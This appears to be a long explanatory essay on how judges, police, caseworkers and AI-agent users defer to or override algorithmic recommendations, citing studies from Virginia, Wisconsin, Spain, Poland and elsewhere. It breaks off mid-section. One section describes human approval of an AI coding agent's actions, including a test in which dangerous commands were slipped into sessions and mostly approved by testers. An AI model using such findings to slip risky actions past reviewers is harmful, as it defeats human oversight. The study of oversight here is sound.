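Virginia's judges have received sentencing recommendations based on risk scores since the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the recommendations' influence on judges shrank over time.

### Virginia's recommendation to avoid prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to free up prison beds, set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a score to choose which ones. It predicts whether someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offense will be convicted of another felony within three years. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total is below a cutoff, they tick "Recommended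 for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative, called diversion, is probation or, for someone who would otherwise go to prison, a shorter jail term.

The whole state began using the score in July 2002. Judges face almost no consequences for ignoring the box. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the commission counts both diversion and a sentence in the usual range as compliant.

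Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's influence by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff, as Albright did in Kentucky. Those just above it, who had no recommendation for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Yet judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion. They also diverted 16 percent of the defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation.

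The lack of a recommendation also influenced judges, some of whom apparently treated it as a reason to imprison. Officials meant the score only to reduce punishment, but average sentences for the offenders it covered did not fall compared with those for other offenders. Sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest.

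Virginia's separate score for sex offenders can only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50, 100 or 300 percent, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent on average after it was introduced. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gives them something to point to if the public objects to a lenient sentence. These interviews support the blame explanation more directly than Albright's evidence from Kentucky, but they can't show how much of the fall happened because judges felt protected from blame.

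### Leniency toward young defendants

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the nonviolent score, more than the 9 points for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, so judges' decisions differed most from the score for young defendants. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

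Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The table shows the change for defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

| | Actual change | Simulated change with full adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +45% |

The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 53 percent. By either figure, judges imposed only about a quarter of the extra punishment that the score implied for young people. According to the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall.

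These results partly support Donohue's concern that a risk score leads judges to neglect the other aims of sentencing. Young defendants received longer sentences once judges had the score. But judges still treated youth as a reason for leniency, even though the score counted it against the defendant.

Whether these overrides corrected errors depends on the purpose of the sentence. If it was only to prevent crime, judges gave up some of the score's benefit, though the researchers found no robust evidence that introducing the score reduced reoffending. They also built a second risk score with machine learning and found that judges' departures from the official score did not match it, so there is no sign that judges were overriding because they could see risks the official score had missed.

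Some of this independence was harmful. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences.

### How the influence faded

Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison at the cutoff for each overlapping two-year period. The gap in sentences was largest in fiscal years 2003–2004, the first two years of statewide use, and had narrowed by 2004–2005. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

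The change at the cutoff is better evidence than the falling diversion rate, which could reflect a different mix of cases. The commission also raised the cutoff slightly in 2004 and revised the score in 2013. Comparing similar defendants within the same two years avoids most of these problems. It does not show whether judges lost interest or were replaced by new judges who never had any, and there may still be a gap too small to detect.

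Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty drew judges' attention to the score at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. They cite a statewide survey by John Monahan and colleagues in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38 percent said they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge told Brandon Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Some overrides had a practical cause, since a judge may agree with the recommendation but have nowhere to send the defendant. Research by Garrett and colleagues suggests that judges divert more low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

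Kentucky's reform followed a similar course. Albright's study shows that recommendations to release defendants had a large effect after the 2011 law. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, found that the law changed bail decisions significantly but only slightly increased the number of people released. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits, even though they had to give a brief reason each time they overrode a recommendation.

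In both states, judges could easily reject the advice, and it lost influence. This is weaker evidence about places like Alabama after 2013, where a judge needed a specific legal ground to depart from the recommendation.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A team from Harvard and other universities arranged for a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, to withhold the recommendation at random, whereas in Virginia the defendants who received a score were not chosen at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the Dane County study as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

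The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and tested the Public Safety Assessment together with the county's own matrix of recommendations. Court staff calculated a recommendation in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to get out, and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

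Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

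| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it. When the judge did see it, the rate was 75.5 percent according to the trial's own table, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give it as 70 percent. Only the difference of 5.6 points measures the recommendation's influence, and its margin of error is about 4 points either way. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge disagreed with about 30 percent of them, and seeing them reduced those disagreements by a little under a fifth.

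The last row explains why Imai and colleagues could find "little overall impact" on decisions in the same cases. The recommendation made the judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others, and the two changes almost canceled out. A study that looked only at the total amount of cash bail would have missed this influence. Greiner and colleagues noticed another sign of it. The type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the judge had the printout.

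A summary of *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the full 30 months, also describes a modest shift toward the recommendations. The shift was larger for some defendants. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not.

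These results may describe only one judge. A Harvard Gazette article (2024) on the study and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) both say that only one took part. Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the county's title for the officials who hold these hearings, so others may have joined in the later cases. Either way, the 1,891 cases give a fairly precise estimate of how this judge responded but almost no information about how much judges differ.

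During the trial period, the Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing in which Dane County commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide on bond for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. If judges mostly use a score to settle close calls, the score will change a small share of decisions, as it did in the trial.

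### Whether the recommendations improved decisions

Nobody can see how a person who received cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond, so researchers cannot count all of a judge's errors. Random assignment lets them estimate the change in errors anyway. Suppose an error is either a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime, or cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of them in one group, fewer of them must be getting cash bail. It follows that

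change in error rate = change in *R* − change in *S*

where *R* is the share of all cases with a signature bond and a new arrest, and *S* is the share with a signature bond and no new arrest. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, *R* was 22.4 percent without the recommendation and 21.3 percent with it, and *S* was 52.4 and 53.1 percent. Errors therefore fell by a little under 2 points. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The trial found no significant improvement, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one, or moderate harm.

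The full trial found no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail either. In 28 percent of cases with the recommendation and 27 percent without it, the person was accused of a new crime before the case ended. Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If so, outcomes would have been about the same whether the judge followed every recommendation or none, so the similar outcomes are not evidence that the judge was good at catching bad advice.

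Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the recommendations alone did worse than the judge, mainly because following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it. The recommendations were for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed "to be too harsh". A judge in this court who had deferred more would probably have made worse decisions.

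### Judges who improve on the algorithm

This result does not necessarily contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that 90 percent of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their study held the number of releases equal, while the Wisconsin comparison also counts the recommendations' overall harshness against them. The Wisconsin judge could have done better than the recommendations simply by being more lenient, without any special skill at judging individuals.

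The mid-Atlantic study, published in 2025, also examined what the successful 10 percent of judges knew. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. They then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. The extra details improved its predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm and worsened them for the others, which suggests that the better judges used this information more consistently.

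The judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't both used information it lacked. Those who beat it were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

The study covered 62 judges, so the successful group has only about six members. That is enough to suggest what useful overrides look like, but too few to show how a court should select or train judges to make them. The result also makes a general instruction to "use your own judgment" look risky, since most judges in this court would have done better by overriding the risk scores less often.

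### Whether seeing more recommendations increases deference

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge saw a recommendation in only half the cases. Raji and Liu argue that this could make the recommendations' influence look smaller than it would be in normal use. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who often has no score may settle on a method that ignores it. The judge might also learn what the score usually recommends and apply that to cases without one, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

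In the simplest version of their model, when a judge would otherwise disagree with a recommendation,

chance of following it = *b* + *a* × *e*

where *e* is the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a recommendation, *b* is the chance of following one with no such experience, and *a* is the strength of the effect of exposure. In Wisconsin *e* was one half, and the judge gave way in about 19 percent of would-be disagreements. The model has its largest effect if *b* is zero and all of the response came from exposure. In that case *a* is about 0.37, and a judge who saw every recommendation would give way in 37 percent of disagreements instead of 19. The share of decisions matching the recommendation would rise from 75.5 percent to about 81. That would double the measured influence but still leave many overrides.

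Raji and Liu also describe a threshold version, in which judges ignore recommendations until they have seen enough of them and then follow every one. A short trial could miss that change. The threshold version doesn't fit this judge well, though, because the trial found a partial response.

Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected the next by shuffling the order of the cases, and found none. Raji and Liu point out that the judge's average exposure to recommendations stays at about one half in any order, so the test could not detect this problem. A better design would assign some judges to see recommendations in all their cases and others in none.

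Greater exposure can also reduce deference, as it does in two of Raji and Liu's three models. Judges may stop responding to the tool when it marks too many people as high-risk, or lose trust in it as they see it make mistakes. The researchers tested all three models on the trial's data with simulated judges. Under the first model, assigning cases differently changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the models determined how the simulated judges behaved, this result shows how wrong a trial could be but is not evidence of how real judges act.

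Virginia's experience partly tests the first model. Nobody there withheld scores for an experiment, and officials completed them in about 70 percent of the cases that seemed eligible. Judges saw them regularly for years, and the scores became less influential. This decline fits a loss of trust or interest better than growing dependence.

### How far the evidence reaches

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" on risk tools. They cite Virginia's decline, the Wisconsin trial, and the frequent overrides in all three main American studies. Their conclusion is well supported for those courts, but it is a weaker guide to other kinds of advice.

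The tools in these studies are simple and use facts that judges already have. A judge who knows that a score counts missed court dates but not mental illness has an obvious reason to override it for a mentally ill defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that language models could in theory draw on material such as clinical reports. Judges would then find it harder to identify something the tool had missed. More accurate predictions would also give judges more reason to defer. In Virginia, neither the official score nor the researchers' alternative explained more than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, so judges lost little by ignoring the official score.

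Nearly all of this research is American, and much of it is weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis that linked risk tools to somewhat less incarceration, but more than half of its 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. They also call for more research that follows judges over time. Virginia is the main case in which researchers measured a score's influence repeatedly over many years, but they studied only one tool, which judges could reject without explanation.

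A judge who overrides a score may be deferring to the prosecutor instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, which found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In Dane County, Greiner and colleagues observed that when the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one. Some of the 24.5 percent of decisions that went against the printout's recommendation may therefore have followed the prosecutor's. To find out, researchers would need to record the prosecutor's request in each case and compare its influence with that of the score.

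## Human reviewers of AI outside sentencing

Judges in Virginia and Wisconsin often went against recommendations based on risk scores. European police officers, prison staff and caseworkers override comparable tools in about one case in 20, or less often. This may be because they have less status and independence than judges, but there are other possible reasons.

### Police, prisons and job centers in Europe

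Spain's police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer fills in an online form with the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that guides how closely the police protect her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases, although they could raise it by hand. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials gave about the same figure ten years later.

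Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending before decisions on parole and short leaves. Staff enter the risk factors, and about 100 "validators" confirm or change the result. The risk level they choose matches the algorithm's in at least 95 percent of cases, according to an official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

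From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Caseworkers had the final say but changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022).

Rates this low put a ceiling on how many errors the reviewers can have corrected, since each correction requires an override:

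corrective power ≤ share of recommendations overridden / share of recommendations that are wrong

A 2014 official report on RisCanvi allows a rough estimate of the share of the tool's errors that validators corrected. The tool had rated 77 percent of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not reoffend as low risk. More than four in five inmates rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 11 percent of inmates reoffended. Counting as errors both medium or high ratings for inmates who did not reoffend and low ratings for those who did, the tool was wrong about roughly 410 inmates in every 1,000. If validators changed 50 ratings in every 1,000 and every change was right, they corrected about 12 percent of the errors.

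The developers have revised the tool since 2014, and the 95 percent figure is an official's estimate. A medium rating is also not a firm prediction that someone will reoffend, so calling it an error is harsh. But the gap between 50 and 410 is wide enough that validators probably left most misleading ratings in place.

A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom the police had assessed, and VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, The Star reports. These figures don't show that officers should have spotted all 55. The psychologist in charge of VioGén puts a woman's chance of being killed after reporting abuse at about one in 10,000. The review also covered only women who were killed, so it leaves out women with low ratings who came to no further harm.

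A low rating can also influence a second reviewer. In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported threats from her husband, whom she had recorded saying "We will all end up dead and me in jail". The police report listed the risk as low. A judge then refused to bar him from seeing their two daughters, partly because of that rating, and seven months later their father killed both girls.

Lack of training is a more plausible explanation for the officers' deference than lack of time, since they spend at least a couple of hours taking a report. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two main police forces, had 654 specialists in violence against women and children, fewer than one per station. In 2019 the system's managers added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. If the new ratings are more accurate, officers had left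 many dangerous cases rated too low, although they could have raised the ratings by hand.

### Overrides that leave no record

The Polish figure looks like strong evidence of deference, because many caseworkers disliked the tool. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job-center staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Some may have found it useless because it told them what they already knew. But staff also had good reason to disagree with it, because the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the others, without any statistical analysis of those people's needs.

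Caseworkers had to give a reason only if they changed the profile, which made accepting it easier. They could also get a different profile without overriding the software. It calculated the profile from 24 answers, and the caseworker entered 16 of them after interviewing the person. If the caseworker changed an answer to get a different result, the records would show that the caseworker had accepted the recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found both these workarounds and a reluctance to correct the computer. Because of the workarounds, the true rate of disagreement was higher than 4 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

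American pretrial officers calculate risk scores for judges and can influence the results. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with these scores and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the pretrial tool must justify it to the court in writing, but officers also described changing the inputs without leaving a record. A judge who then follows the score is partly following the officer's opinion. For example, one input is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and an officer said he counted any job that filled the hours, whether or not the person paid taxes on it.

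Where reviewers have little independence, even hidden resistance may be rare. US immigration officers use a tool that recommends whether to detain someone. *Risk assessment as policy* describes their "near-complete unwillingness" to override it in favor of release, and suggests that they may lack the independence to do so. The paper also points out that an agency can use such recommendations to change its policy without announcing the change. If officers always follow the tool, the people who adjust it decide who is detained.

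### Child-welfare workers who caught errors

Staff at child-welfare hotlines in the United States also have less status than judges, yet there is evidence that their overrides help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. They see a risk score based on public records and hear the caller's account, which the score doesn't include.

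For a time, a software glitch caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. Workers did not know which scores were wrong, so the glitch tested whether they would correct errors, much as Maryland's copying mistakes tested whether judges would follow wrong advice. Workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

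*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. Under the algorithm, there would have been a 20 percent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. A smaller gap does not by itself mean more accurate decisions, and the paper's results on accuracy were more mixed. Riley contrasts the smaller gap with pretrial courts, where overrides have more often favored white defendants.

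The hotline workers' advantage probably came from the caller's account, which gave them separate evidence to check the score against. In Spain, by contrast, the formula uses answers from the officer's interview with the woman. An officer who misunderstands her passes the mistake on to the formula and is less likely to notice that the result is wrong.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can act by itself, for example by running code or sending messages. People who supervise one may have to approve each action before it happens. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for this approval by default until August 2026. Users approved 97 percent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed before starting a task.

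Most commands are safe, so an approval rate of 97 percent could be close to ideal. To find out whether people caught the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on screen. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

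This is unusually direct evidence that approval becomes automatic, and the change happened within one session rather than over years. However, Anthropic published it to justify replacing human approval with the automated check. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who could lose a company's data. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

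Over a longer period, users more often stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that approved some commands in advance.

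### What the approval figures leave out

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt it more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (the work it does between one instruction and the next pause), compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

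That is reasonable, but users don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the tech site The Decoder, gives a more skeptical reading under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even after the increase, these users let about 91 percent of turns run uninterrupted.

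The comparison could also make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's attitude had changed, because people who distrust the agent may give it up before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that some of the shift may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit preferences they already had.

Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, human involvement also appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds.

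Developers have responded by asking people less often. The coding tool Cursor also has an automated reviewer, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of the chats that use it. Someone who receives a request in one chat out of 14 may take it more seriously than someone who receives 50 in an afternoon. But they may also have lost track of what the agent is doing, and we can't tell which from the rate of interruptions.

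### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who still wants to check the AI may gradually lose the ability to do so. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021.

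The researchers looked at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who grow used to the AI's help become less attentive without it.

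The last row of the table shows that doctors who had the AI's help also found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. This is a problem for that explanation, because something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose by 74 percent between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Nobody assigned patients to the AI at random, so the later patients without AI may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but could not adjust for every difference between the groups.

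Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of attention, which they could perhaps recover quickly. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss but does not establish it. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months and then tested everyone without it would be more convincing.

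### How AI could change what judges notice

Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of federal judges, and 112 replied. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and nearly one in four used one weekly or daily. Because the sample is small, the first figure could be off by about 9 points either way, and by more if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

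More judges used AI for legal research (30 percent) than for reviewing documents (15.5 percent). More than 45 percent said their court had not offered any training. One in three allowed AI in their chambers, 20 percent formally prohibited it, and about 24 percent had no official policy.

These uses need not produce a recommendation, so a judge may have nothing to override. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks argue that AI could still affect judges more deeply than by limiting their discretion. According to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), AI tools are likely to draw judges' attention away from the particulars of each case or reinforce biases they already have. Over time, judges might become worse at recognizing which facts matter.

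Suppose an AI summary of a long file mentions a defendant's missed court dates but leaves out that he was in the hospital. A judge who relies on the summary can weigh everything in it carefully and still reach the wrong decision. An adherence rate could not reveal this error of omission, because the judge never accepted or rejected any advice about the hospital.

Van Domselaar and Banks argue from three hypothetical cases, so their conclusion is a prediction rather than a finding. A human law clerk's summary can leave out the same fact as an AI's, and an AI might point out a fact that a tired judge would have missed. Researchers could test the argument by giving some judges the full file and others a summary, then asking which facts they remember and consider important.

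### Two European legal responses

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization could once try to avoid this rule by having a human make the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, however, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The score's producer then needs a legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent, and the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Like the US Supreme Court in *Peugh*, the court considered how much a number influences decisions in practice.

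Before the ruling, the law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 has "a big hole" for tools such as RisCanvi, whose results do not oblige anyone to act. The SCHUFA reasoning narrows that gap for credit scores, and it might have covered Poland's profiling of the unemployed if the government had not already ended it. It does not directly settle how the law treats police and prison tools, because a separate EU directive with a similar rule covers data used in criminal justice. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) places the latest version of VioGén mainly under Spain's law on police data.

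Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

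These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as policing, hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the duties will cover simple formulas like RisCanvi's, which uses no machine learning, depends on how courts interpret the Act's definition of AI.

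The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that the oversight requirement is ineffective in practice because of automation bias and pressure on civil servants to act defensively. The European override rates give this some support, but they predate the duties. The requirement's effect will depend largely on how regulators read "effectively". If it only means that an overseer has the power to change a result, Spain's police could probably comply while keeping 95 percent of VioGén's ratings. If it means that overseers must catch a reasonable share of errors, organizations will have to measure how well their overseers correct errors, which few do.

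### When the system is better at the task than its reviewer

All of these reviewers face a harder problem as the systems improve. Deference becomes easier to justify when the advice is more accurate than the reviewer, but it also becomes harder for a reviewer to add anything. If *s* is the share of recommendations that are right and *c* is the reviewer's corrective power, review reduces the number of errors only if

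wrongful override rate < *c* × (1 − *s*) / *s*

A reviewer who catches half of the wrong recommendations can afford fewer and fewer mistakes as *s* rises.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Highest wrongful override rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 8 |
| 90% | 1 in 18 |
| 99% | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,998 |

The reviewer is also unlikely to keep catching half of the mistakes as the system improves. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain may also be hard for people to see. Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence of this, because the testers and the automated check received the same dangerous commands.

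| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught but about 5 percent of those it missed. Adding a human after the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and these testers were not trying to find what an automated check had missed. But a reviewer's overall corrective power, here 13.6 percent, can overstate how much that person adds to a system that already catches most errors.

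Reviewers also find it harder to learn from experience. A programmer who objects to a short piece of code can test it and discover that the objection was wrong. If the agent's work is too complex to check, the programmer may be unable to tell afterward whether an override was a mistake.

People can still have good reason to override an AI that is more capable than they are. A user may reject an agent's plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes a risk the user doesn't want, and the user can be right about that even if the agent is the better programmer. Such disagreements may partly explain the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans.

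## Ways to keep human review able to correct errors

A reviewer who reads a recommendation before assessing the case may never form an independent view. Some remedies try to preserve the reviewer's independent judgment, and others check whether the reviewer still catches mistakes. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly on people recruited online rather than on judges.

### Judgment before advice

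The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the recommendation. Bennett, the federal judge who thinks anchoring has kept sentences close to the guidelines, proposes doing this with the presentence report by moving the guideline calculation to the end. In the more than 3,500 reports he had read, the calculation always came before most of the other information a judge must consider.

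In the bank robbery case, the judge would first read about the crime and the robber's life, then write down a tentative range, perhaps 54–66 months. Next she would see other figures, such as the average sentence for similar robberies in her district and nationally. She would look at the guideline range of 78–97 months last and decide how much weight to give it. If she settled on 70 months, she could compare that with her tentative range to see roughly how much the figures had changed her judgment.

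Bennett thinks any federal judge could adopt this practice without a change in the law. In *Gall*, the Supreme Court called the guidelines "the starting point and the initial benchmark", but Bennett reads this as a rule for the sentencing hearing that leaves judges free to prepare for it in any order. Anne Traum also wants judges to consider the range later, but she believes the Court's decisions do not allow it.

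Bennett did not test his proposal. It may work less well for experienced judges, who can often guess the range from the facts of the crime. Experiments with other people suggest that judging first helps, but only partly. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed an earlier study in which people predicted whether defendants would break their release terms, then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. This order produced the most accurate predictions of any tested. But in 36 percent of cases the person's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final prediction worse.

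People seem more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are less confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had answered first. People switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 percent when they were most confident. Answering first would therefore protect correct answers best among people who know when they are right. The sample is small and the analysis was exploratory.

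The main drawback is the extra time, since the reviewer has to decide every case before getting any help. People may also resist this way of working. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that forced 199 participants to think harder about an AI's suggestions. The designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

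### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also withhold its advice when the advice would probably make the decision worse. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each estimated how likely 50 real defendants were to break their release terms. The researchers already knew whether each defendant had done so. They trained software on earlier participants' predictions to recognize when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. The software compared the person's first estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only when it predicted an improvement.

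The experiment had five treatments and 54,800 predictions. The researchers scored each prediction in two ways:

- Linear score = 1 − error
- Quadratic score = 1 − error²

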